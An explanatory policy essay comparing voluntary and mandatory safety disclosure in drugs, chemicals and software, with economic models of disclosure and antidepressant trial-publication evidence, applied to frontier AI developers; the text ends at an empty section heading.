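# Voluntary and Mandatory Safety Disclosure: Precedents from Drugs, Chemicals and Software for Frontier AI

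## What counts as safety disclosure, and who is told

Safety disclosure means telling people what they do not yet know about a product's dangers. The company that makes the product usually learns of these dangers first, because it runs the tests, receives the complaints and keeps the records, but doctors, workers and independent researchers also discover some. For decades, US federal law has required drug and chemical companies to report some of what they learn. Software makers and the researchers who test their products developed their own disclosure customs, with much less legal backing. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now face the same questions about what to disclose and to whom. Their best-known public document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks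 and safeguards at release.

Disclosure is voluntary where no law requires it, even if customers, journals or peers press for it. It is mandatory where a law requires it and penalises failure to disclose. A company that discloses voluntarily can publish favourable findings and withhold unfavourable ones.

Much of what Americans disclose about drugs, chemicals and software goes to two federal agencies and one public list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of medicines, medical devices, food and several other types of products (FDA, *What We Do*). It decides whether a company may sell a new drug and collects reports of harm afterwards.

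The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. EPA says its powers under the act include ordering manufacturers to test a substance and requiring them to submit their unpublished health studies.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program is a shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can use. It gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a page from the federal standards institute NIST, the program began in 1999, the MITRE corporation maintains it with federal sponsorship, and authorised companies and researchers in many countries also assign the numbers.

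### Three kinds of finding

A safety finding is a test result, an incident or a discovered flaw that bears on whether a product can cause harm. What people can do with it depends a good deal on when they learn of it.

Test results obtained before a product goes on sale can reveal risks when few people, or none, have been exposed to it. In a drug trial, the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, must tell both FDA and every participating investigator about potential serious risks within 15 days of determining that the information qualifies for reporting, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Chemical firms must likewise notify EPA of substantial risks under section 8(e) of TSCA. This duty has no exemption for research and development, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*. Evidence disclosed this early can be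 thin. EPA (2022) explained that the notices range from short memos to full laboratory studies, often concern substances not yet in commercial production, and may contain too little information to support a risk assessment.

Harm observed in use is better evidence in that it comes from real users, but worse in that nobody controlled the conditions. In the drug field, an adverse event is harm to a patient after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, also covers overdose, withdrawal and a drug's failure to have its expected effect. Leaving causation out of the definition is practical because one patient's heart attack seldom shows what caused it, while a cluster of heart attacks across many reports may point to a cause. FDA values the reports for such patterns. Under the rule, a company can file a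 report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, defines a software vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. A vulnerability may not have harmed anyone yet, and whether it does depends on whether an attacker exploits it before the maker repairs it. Publishing a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw can therefore cause harm by helping attackers, whereas a warning about a toxic solvent does not make the solvent more toxic. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to federal agencies, gives this risk as a reason for agencies to encourage researchers to come to them first.

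Frontier AI yields findings of all these kinds. A developer may learn in testing that a model could help someone build a weapon, discover after release that a user has used it to cause harm, or hear from an outsider about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak is much like a software vulnerability, because publishing it helps others use it. The weapons result comes from testing, like a finding from a drug trial, but publishing it in full can also help people who want to build weapons.

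### Four recipients

Someone with a safety finding can report it to a regulator, the product's maker, other firms in the industry or the public, but telling one of them does not automatically inform the others.

Section 8(e) requires companies to send EPA notices about chemical risks, but no statute requires EPA to publish them. EPA did so anyway for many years, and by the late 2010s a single employee was posting them online, mostly by hand. That employee retired in December 2018. EPA acknowledged that regular posting stopped in 2019 and resumed only on 25 January 2022. Companies kept sending notices in the meantime, and the agency's own risk assessors could read them. Outsiders could still request copies from the docket centre or visit its reading room, but those options mostly help people who already suspect that a relevant notice exists.

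In March 2026, FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on drugs and other products, and announced that it would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note for pharmaceutical companies, points out that the launch did not change FDA's requirements for submitting the information.

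In software, outsiders often discover vulnerabilities, so the vendor may not know about them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, and publication follows after a fix or an agreed deadline. CISA acts as a go-between. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says that if a vendor does not respond or will not set a reasonable timetable for repair, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, even if there is no patch.

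An embargo is the period before publication when some parties know about a finding and the public, including ordinary users of the product, does not. The informed group can be large. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, generally shares information about a flaw with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. That often includes vendors whose products do not have the flaw, outside experts, its own sponsors and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk.

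Even publication may tell the public less than it seems to. A CVE number identifies a flaw, but MITRE and the other bodies that assign the numbers don't help to repair it. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, which help administrators decide what to fix first. NIST (2026) reported that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that a backlog remained even though its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. More than 67,000 new entries had appeared in 2026 by 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). NIST still lists flaws outside its priorities, but analyses them only if someone asks and resources allow.

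### Degrees of compulsion

Law is the strongest of several pressures to disclose, but some disclosure is entirely voluntary. Anyone who holds information about a software flaw can publish it at any time, as CISA reminds federal agencies, though some researchers stay silent because they fear legal reprisal. EPA also receives voluntary submissions, which it has filed since 1977 under the heading "For Your Information". They come from unions, universities, trade associations and others whom section 8(e) does not bind, but also from manufacturers unsure whether their evidence amounts to a substantial risk. Two companies with similar rat studies might therefore both submit them to EPA, one because it believes the law requires it and the other voluntarily.

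An industry code, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, adds a promise to other firms. A firm that breaks such a promise typically risks its standing or membership rather than a fine. A private gatekeeper has more power over the discloser because it controls something the discloser wants. Leading medical journals, for example, will not publish a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it at the outset, so a researcher who needs the publication has little choice but to comply, although no official has ordered it.

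A statute can back a disclosure requirement with penalties. FDA may withdraw approval of a drug, ending its sale, if the company fails to keep records and make the required reports. TSCA carries civil and criminal penalties, and the employees who manage a firm's section 8(e) reporting are personally liable. California's SB 53 has since imposed a statutory reporting duty on frontier developers. Agency guidance on a statute may not be binding, however. Section 8(e) requires companies to inform EPA "immediately", and the familiar 30-day limit comes from EPA's guidance. EPA tells companies that they must report but that the policies in the guidance do not bind them. The CVE program may also move towards a firmer legal footing. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal to formalise the program, along with officials' warnings that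 rules could limit its ability to adapt.

Every mandatory duty also needs a trigger, the event or finding that starts it. For a drug on the market, an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected triggers the fastest report. Serious events include death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it or lists only a less severe form. For example, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis. The company must report the event within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information.

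Section 8(e), by contrast, requires a company to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. Under EPA's guidance, companies weigh the seriousness of the effect against the fact or probability of its occurrence. For the most serious health effects, the chemical's presence in commerce is sufficient evidence of exposure. For other health effects and for environmental effects, there must be potential for significant exposure. The company must therefore judge its own evidence before any duty begins. A regulator can compare a case report with a label far more easily than it can check a company's interpretation of its own toxicology. Drug law also leaves some room for judgement. When the event comes from a study conducted after approval, the 15-day duty applies only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that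 the drug caused it.

### Information sharing and incident reporting

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates information sharing from incident reporting, two activities that discussions of AI often conflate. The Forum is an industry body whose member companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. No particular event triggers the exchange, and participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The obligation to report usually comes from a law, a regulation or an order.

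The recipient alone does not determine whether a disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. A developer that chooses to brief a government agency on early test results is sharing information voluntarily, even if the agency is a regulator.

The Forum's channel is an example of sharing among peers. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and "capabilities of concern", such as skill in offensive hacking or help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The pilot covers the six companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments. A finding shared this way therefore reaches competitors before it reaches any regulator or the public, unless the developer also discloses it elsewhere. The Forum says the first year led to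 concrete safety improvements at member firms but describes none of them.

The Forum also argues for keeping mandatory triggers narrow. In its view, near misses and other warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels, because a broad duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and because firms will share less with one another if sharing exposes them to a duty to report. The second worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file, and drug law offers another way to handle the volume. It requires companies to report minor events too, but only quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. The 15-day deadline is reserved for events that are both serious and unexpected. The parallel is imperfect, since an adverse event has happened to a patient and an AI near miss may not have affected anyone. Section 8(e) is closer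 on that point, because evidence of risk triggers it even if nobody has been injured.

| Industry | Example | Finding | Recipient | Degree of compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 15-day report of a serious, unexpected adverse event | Harm observed in use | Regulator (FDA) | Statute with penalties, including loss of approval |
| Chemicals | Section 8(e) notice of a worrying toxicity study | Test result, sometimes before sale | Regulator (EPA) | Statute with civil and criminal penalties |
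| Software | Researcher's private report of a vulnerability | Flaw that nobody has yet exploited | Maker first, public later | Free choice |
| Frontier AI | Jailbreak shared under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Flaw, exploited or not | Industry peers | Voluntary industry agreement |

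## Would firms disclose without a law? The economic argument

The usual case for mandatory disclosure is that a firm with a bad test result gains by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions it gains nothing. If buyers read silence as bad news, every firm but the worst does better by disclosing. Economists call this result unravelling, and it depends on four premises:

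- The firm knows how good its product is, and buyers know that it knows.
- The firm may be vague or silent, but it cannot lie. In Grossman's model anyone can check a claim after the sale at no cost, as with the weight of a diamond.
- Disclosure costs the firm nothing.
- Buyers ask themselves why a firm would withhold something, and pay accordingly.

Suppose five firms sell heaters that look identical but differ in safety. A buyer who knew how safe each heater was would pay $100 for the safest, $80 for the next, then $60, $40 and $20. If all five firms stay silent, buyers will offer only the average, $60. The two safest firms then gain by publishing their test results, and once they do, buyers have reason to think the remaining heaters are less safe.

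| Heaters whose makers are still silent | What buyers pay for a silent firm's heater | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| $100, $80, $60, $40, $20 | $60 | The $100 and $80 firms |
| $60, $40, $20 | $40 | The $60 firm |
| $40, $20 | $30 | The $40 firm |
| $20 | $20 | Nobody |

Disclosing makes no difference to the last firm, because buyers have already worked out what it sells. The rounds in the table are steps in the reasoning. Buyers who reason this way will offer $20 for a silent firm's heater from the start, even if they have no past experience of the firms.

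Full disclosure does not depend on competition either. Grossman's example is a monopolist selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have promised seven. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism" and showed that a salesman's best response to it is full disclosure.

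Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary when disclosure costs nothing, although his argument relies on either guarantees that buyers can enforce or a ban on lying. He also thought a broad disclosure law could do harm. Under such a law, buyers could sue after something goes wrong and search the seller's records for a fact the seller should have mentioned. Sellers who expect such suits may disclose so much that buyers can no longer pick out what matters.

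But he advised readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution" and did not expect the theorem to hold where disclosure is costly. He also allowed that a general duty to disclose is useful when buyers do not know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. Safety findings often present the same problem. A patient who has never heard of a rare liver reaction will not notice that the manufacturer has failed to mention it.

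### When buyers cannot tell whether the firm has tested

In the heater example, buyers can infer a bad result from a firm's silence because they know that it has a result. Milgrom acknowledged that his model depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. His buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying cases where buyers cannot verify how much data a seller has, but left that to others.

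Managers often hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but would not change the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) attributes this to investors' uncertainty about whether the manager has any information to release. Similarly, a firm with a bad product test result can pass for one that never ran the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same strategy with a test that is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether an undisclosed result was bad or inconclusive.

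A simple example shows how much bad products are protected when buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has a test result. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay exactly what they expect a product to be worth. A share *p* of firms have a test result, and the rest know no more than buyers do. Firms with results above a threshold *t* disclose them, and firms with results below it stay silent.

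Two groups are therefore silent. The untested firms make up 1 − *p* of the market, and their products are worth ½ on average. The firms hiding bad results make up *p* × *t* of the market, and their products are worth *t*/2 on average. Buyers pay any silent firm the average across both groups. A firm whose result is exactly *t* must earn the same whether it discloses or not, so that average must equal *t*:

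*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying both sides by the bottom line gives:

(1 − *p*)*t* + *pt*² = (1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2

Doubling everything and collecting the terms on one side gives a quadratic equation:

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

Its positive solution simplifies to:

*t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)]

If half of firms hold a result (*p* = 0.5), √0.5 is about 0.707, and the disclosure threshold *t* is 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or about 0.41. A firm with a result of 0.3 therefore stays silent, because buyers will pay it 0.41 if it says nothing. If 90% of firms hold a result, √0.1 is about 0.316 and *t* falls to about 0.24, so the same firm discloses. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold slowly falls to zero and unravelling returns. Even when 99% of firms hold a result, those with results below about 0.09 still hide them.

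At first, more testing does little to reduce the number of hidden results. When half of firms have a test result, about 21% of all firms are hiding one. When 90% have one, the figure is about 22%, although the hidden results are worse on average. Firms that have not tested also lose. At *p* = ½, their products are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.41, because buyers suspect the firms of hiding bad results.

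The calculation also suggests a remedy weaker than ordering firms to publish results. If buyers could see which firms had run tests, they would again take a tested firm's silence as a sign of bad results. A firm would find it hard to arrange this by itself, because it can show buyers a test report but can hardly prove that no report exists.

Buyers may also know that a firm has data but be unable to absorb all of it. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of evidence and a buyer who can take in only a few. In the equilibrium he described, the salesman reports the most favourable few, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the weakest item reported. A sceptical buyer therefore makes some allowance for selective disclosure, but doesn't learn whether the unreported results are mediocre or alarming.

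### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model shows that a cost of disclosure can also stop the unravelling. In Zhu's lecture slides on the model, a manager sees private information about an asset's value and releases it only if it is above a threshold, even though investors understand why the manager withholds worse news.

If quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1 and every firm has tested, a firm at the threshold *t* receives *t* minus the cost *c* if it discloses. If it stays silent, it receives *t*/2, the average of everything below the threshold. The firm at the threshold is indifferent between the two, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. A disclosure cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst 20% of firms silent. Buyers value this group correctly on average, but they can't tell a product worth 0.19 from one worth nothing, which may be the distinction they most need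 for safety.

Preparing and posting a report costs little. Firms often lose more when rivals learn something useful from it. Zhu notes that this kind of cost may fall with time, which would lower the threshold for disclosure and might help explain why firms report some accounting figures late. Delaying a safety finding does more harm than delaying an earnings figure, because people keep using the product in the meantime. The cost of disclosing a safety finding can also depend on the result, which a flat charge does not capture. Bad results are more likely than good ones to lead to lawsuits, so the firms with the most alarming findings may also face the highest cost of disclosing them.

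### When buyers are too trusting

Researchers can test the remaining premise, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, more directly than the others. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) did so in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, using a simple laboratory game. A sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts on the disclosure or the silence. The instructions promised participants cash, in an amount that depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. Participants played through computer terminals and could not talk. The experimenters also asked them what they believed the other side would do or had done.

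Unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld varied with how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding was therefore a sound response to receivers who judged silence too generously, not simply a failure to follow the theory.

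The senders in this game had the information, so receivers could not assume that a silent sender simply didn't know. Real buyers can assume that of a silent firm, and they usually get less feedback than the receivers did. A person who takes a drug and comes to no harm never discovers that the manufacturer withheld a worrying study, and a person who is harmed may never connect the harm to the drug. On the other hand, a laboratory game leaves out doctors, journalists, insurers and large corporate customers, who have the skill and motive to ask what is missing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about consumers choosing alone than about markets with expert buyers.

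If buyers trust silent firms a little too much, many firms can avoid disclosing. Suppose, as before, that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, that every firm has tested and that disclosure is free. If buyers ignore silence altogether, they pay a silent firm 0.5, and every firm below that level stays silent. If they pay a price halfway between 0.5 and the average quality of the silent firms, only firms below one third stay silent. (When firms below *t* stay silent, their average quality is *t*/2. The halfway price is then 0.25 + *t*/4, which equals *t* when *t* is ⅓.) Half-sceptical buyers therefore leave the worst third of products undisclosed, whereas every firm would disclose if buyers were fully sceptical.

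A column on the research at VoxEU, an economics policy site, recommended that policymakers help customers interpret a firm's silence, which could be an alternative to requiring firms to disclose. This might work for a restaurant that does not display its hygiene grade, because customers know that a grade exists. It is less promising when customers don't know what the firm has measured.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

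These failures all favour mandatory disclosure. The strongest argument against it is that a firm which must publish whatever it finds may choose not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Where disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something, so the seller may as well test and publish. Where it is mandatory and firms obey, buyers conclude that a silent seller has not tested, rather than that it is hiding bad results.

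Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, developed the argument for the case of dangerous products. In their model, each firm can pay for a test of how much harm its product is likely to cause, and the test costs some firms more than others. Buyers know the general range of harm but cannot see whether a given firm has tested. Polinsky and Shavell showed that a test is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. A tested firm can publish a good result and hide a bad one, while an untested firm suffers because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

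The following example is loosely based on their model. Ten million people might buy a product that costs nothing to make. If it were harmless, they would value it at anything from $0 to $10, spread evenly. But it will cause every user the same amount of harm, either $2 or $6. The two amounts are equally likely, and only a test can reveal which is correct.

If buyers know the harm is $2, the firm's best price is $4, and it sells 4 million units for $16 million. If they know the harm is $6, its best price is $2, and it sells 2 million units for $4 million. If nobody knows, buyers expect $4 of harm, and the firm's best price is $3, at which it sells 3 million units for $9 million. A firm that tests and discloses therefore earns $10 million on average, only $1 million more than if it did not test. Buyers also benefit, because they can buy more of a safe product and less of a dangerous one. Their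 total surplus rises from $4.5 million to an average of $5 million, but the firm does not count that increase when it decides whether to test.

Suppose the test costs $1.2 million. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm will not pay for it, because testing would raise its profit by only $1 million before subtracting that cost. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm will pay for the test, because buyers expect firms to test and assume the worst about any firm that discloses no result. An untested firm would therefore earn only $4 million, compared with an average of $8.8 million for one that tests. The next table compares this case with a more expensive test.

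| Cost of test | Disclosure rule | Does the firm test? | Firm's average profit | Combined gain to firm and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | Mandatory | No | $9 million | $13.5 million |
| $1.2 million | Voluntary | Yes | $8.8 million | $13.8 million |
| $3 million | Mandatory | No | $9 million | $13.5 million |
| $3 million | Voluntary | Yes | $7 million | $12 million |

With the cheaper test, voluntary disclosure is better by $0.3 million, because it leads the firm to run a test that is worth its cost. With the more expensive test, it is worse by $1.5 million, because the firm pays more for information than it is worth in order to avoid suspicion. The firm earns less under voluntary disclosure in both cases. It would rather prove that it had not tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify this.

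The second result matches a warning in earlier work. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In his model, buyers, not sellers, may need the freedom to keep silent. His article is therefore a poor authority for the claim that mandates on sellers backfire, although it shares the premise that a right to silence encourages investigation. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies his conclusion by arguing that mandatory disclosure stops being ideal when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. That condition is realistic for a manufacturer, and a manufacturer that already suspects a problem has the most reason to avoid confirming it.

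The numerical example also favors voluntary disclosure because every firm tests, so buyers can infer what a silent firm found. Suppose instead that testing is far too expensive for half of the firms, while the rest can test for $1.2 million. Two thirds of the silent firms are now untested, and one third are hiding a result of $6, so buyers expect about $4.67 of harm from a silent firm's product. A firm with a dangerous product can charge $2.67 and sell about 2.7 million units, and half of its customers would not have bought at that price if they had known the danger. Buyers also avoid some untested products that would have been worth buying. Polinsky and Shavell count both kinds of mistake against voluntary disclosure.

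They concluded that either rule can be better, but could not find a simple way to describe when each one is. The argument therefore shows that mandatory disclosure carries a risk, but not that the risk usually outweighs the benefits. The argument is weaker where firms have other reasons to test. In the model, a firm chooses how carefully to make the product before it learns the harm, so it cannot use a bad result to redesign the product. Real firms can, which gives them a reason to test under either rule. The argument is stronger for a finished product that already sells well, because the firm has little to gain from a test and may learn that the product is harmful.

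### Liability and a duty to test

Whether making firms pay for harm changes the comparison between disclosure rules depends on the form of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms respond by taking exactly the required care. They then owe nothing, buyers still bear the remaining harm, and the comparison is the same as it was without liability.

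Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation no longer need to know the risk, so a firm gains nothing by hiding it from them. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome. Prices still reflect the risk, because a firm that expects to pay $6 per user in compensation charges more than one that expects to pay $2. In the numerical example, the firm would charge $8 for the dangerous product, $6 for the safe one and $7 if it had not tested.

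Strict liability removes the firm's incentive to hide a test result, but it does not necessarily give the firm enough incentive to test. In the example, the firm's profits are still $16 million, $4 million or $9 million, as under mandatory disclosure. Testing is therefore still worth only $1 million to the firm, so it does not spend $1.2 million on it.

Full compensation also requires that victims can trace the harm to the product, which is often hard with a drug, and that the firm has enough money to pay, which it may not after a large disaster. Where compensation falls short, buyers need the information again. Even with full compensation, they may need it to protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. Polinsky and Shavell found that a strictly liable firm would then want to disclose even bad news, provided that customers who fail to take reasonable precautions lose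 their claim. Buyers' precautions reduce what the firm has to pay, but the trouble of taking them lowers demand, so the firm wants buyers to take only as many as the risk justifies.

A duty to test deals with the problem more directly. If the law requires the firm to run the $1.2 million test and publish the result, the combined gain is $13.8 million, as high as under voluntary disclosure, and no firm can hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. But if the test costs $3 million, the same duty lowers the combined gain from $13.5 million to $12 million. So the regulator has to know roughly what a test costs and what it might reveal, and the firm usually knows both better.

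A law that requires testing also has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. *Test Design* concludes that if sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Industrial chemicals are a practical example of a duty to report without a general duty to test. AI developers similarly have to choose which dangerous capabilities to look for.

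## Publishing test results: clinical trial registries

FDA will not approve a new drug without clinical trials, but for decades companies had considerable choice over which trials doctors read about. FDA saw the trials companies submitted with their applications, while doctors relied mainly on medical journals, where favourable trials appeared far more often than unfavourable ones. Researchers can compare FDA's records with the journals, so drug trials provide unusually clear evidence of selective disclosure.

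### What FDA saw and what journals published

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies must tell FDA in advance about every trial they intend to use in an application, including how they will measure and analyse the results. Afterwards they submit the raw data, and FDA's statisticians check the analysis. A company therefore cannot easily hide a disappointing trial from FDA or swap its main outcome for a better-looking one.

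The researchers collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients and looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter. Few articles identified the main outcome, so the researchers used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results.

FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. It had judged 24 negative and 12 questionable. The questionable group included trials in which the drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

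| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. In FDA's files, the success rate was 51%. In the 11 trials whose articles conflicted with FDA's judgement, the drug had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. Nine of those articles omitted that result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. The share of trials left unpublished also varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the data, reported it as zero for fluoxetine (Prozac), 60% for sertraline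 and 67% for bupropion.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They divided the difference between the average results on drug and placebo by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. This effect size averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in FDA's files, so the journals overstated the benefit by 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

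Unpublished trials explain only part of the exaggeration. FDA's figures for the trials that reached a journal average 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and overly favorable reporting of the published ones accounts for the other 0.04. A rule that required companies to publish every trial but let them choose which result to highlight would have left much of the problem in place.

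The drugs as a group still beat placebo on the FDA's figures, and the study measured benefits rather than side effects. But a doctor who overestimates a drug's benefit may accept risks that the actual benefit does not justify. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. If journals were partly responsible, pressing companies to write articles would not be enough, and the results would have to be published somewhere other than journals.

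### How registration exposes a missing result

A trial's sponsor registers it by creating an entry in a public database before any results exist. The entry names the trial's main outcome, for example patients' average score on a depression scale after eight weeks. If the trial ends and no results appear, anyone who checks the database can see that they are missing. If an article later highlights sleep quality after four weeks instead, a reader can see from the entry that the outcome has changed.

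Sponsors have to name the outcome in advance because even a useless drug will sometimes look good by luck. With the usual statistical test, such a drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than placebo on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one significantly favours the drug is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a company that can choose its outcome after seeing the results is still much more likely to find a success than one that chose beforehand.

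A public trial registry stops a sponsor from passing for a firm that never ran a test, but only if the registry is close to complete. In January 2008, Paddock reported that Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins, said many studies were still missing from the US registry and the average person did not know this. A reader who wrongly believes that a registry is complete may conclude that a trial missing from it never took place.

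### Three ways to make companies register

US law first required registration in 1997, for trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Enforcement was weak, and companies were slow to add their trials.

A scandal over the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) increased the pressure. The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, and the company settled that year by agreeing to publish summaries of its trial results. FDA later told the makers of paroxetine and certain other antidepressants to add its strongest warning, about suicidal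 thoughts in children and adolescents.

Other evidence on antidepressants for children was also hard to find. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes an analysis of five published trials and six unpublished ones, which the researchers obtained with the UK drug regulator's help. Ordinary doctors therefore had no access to more than half of the trials.

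Also in 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that leading journals would not publish unregistered trials, a rule that applied from 2005. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up to the 2008 study, reports that registration rose by 73% in five months of 2005. Companies responded to the editors much faster than they had to the 1997 law. Some of the increase may be due to the paroxetine case, which was in the news at the same time.

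The rule's strength is that a company must register a trial before it knows the result, so it cannot wait to see whether the trial is worth publishing. A company that does not register gives up the chance to publish a success in a leading journal, which can help it sell the drug. But the rule does not require anyone to publish a failure. It also depends on editors rejecting articles they might like to print, and Turner and colleagues noted that many journals that ostensibly support the policy still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

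The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a legal duty for sponsors to submit results to the registry, generally within one year of the trial's primary completion date. The results must include how many patients entered and left the trial, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes, and adverse events (Gottfried, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results*, 2026). The duty covers negative as well as positive results, and it applies even if the drug never goes on sale (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). Because the results go into a government database, a sponsor does not need an editor's agreement to make them public.

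The law took years to have much effect. A detailed rule explaining the duties came into force only in 2017, with the first deadlines in 2018. The law also leaves out Phase 1 trials, usually the first tests of a drug in people. The Good Men Project cites a 2021 estimate that the law covers a little less than a quarter of all clinical trials.

A duty to publish is unlikely to discourage testing of new drugs, because companies need trials to win approval. It is more likely to discourage optional research, such as a trial comparing a successful drug with a cheaper rival.

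### Compliance and enforcement

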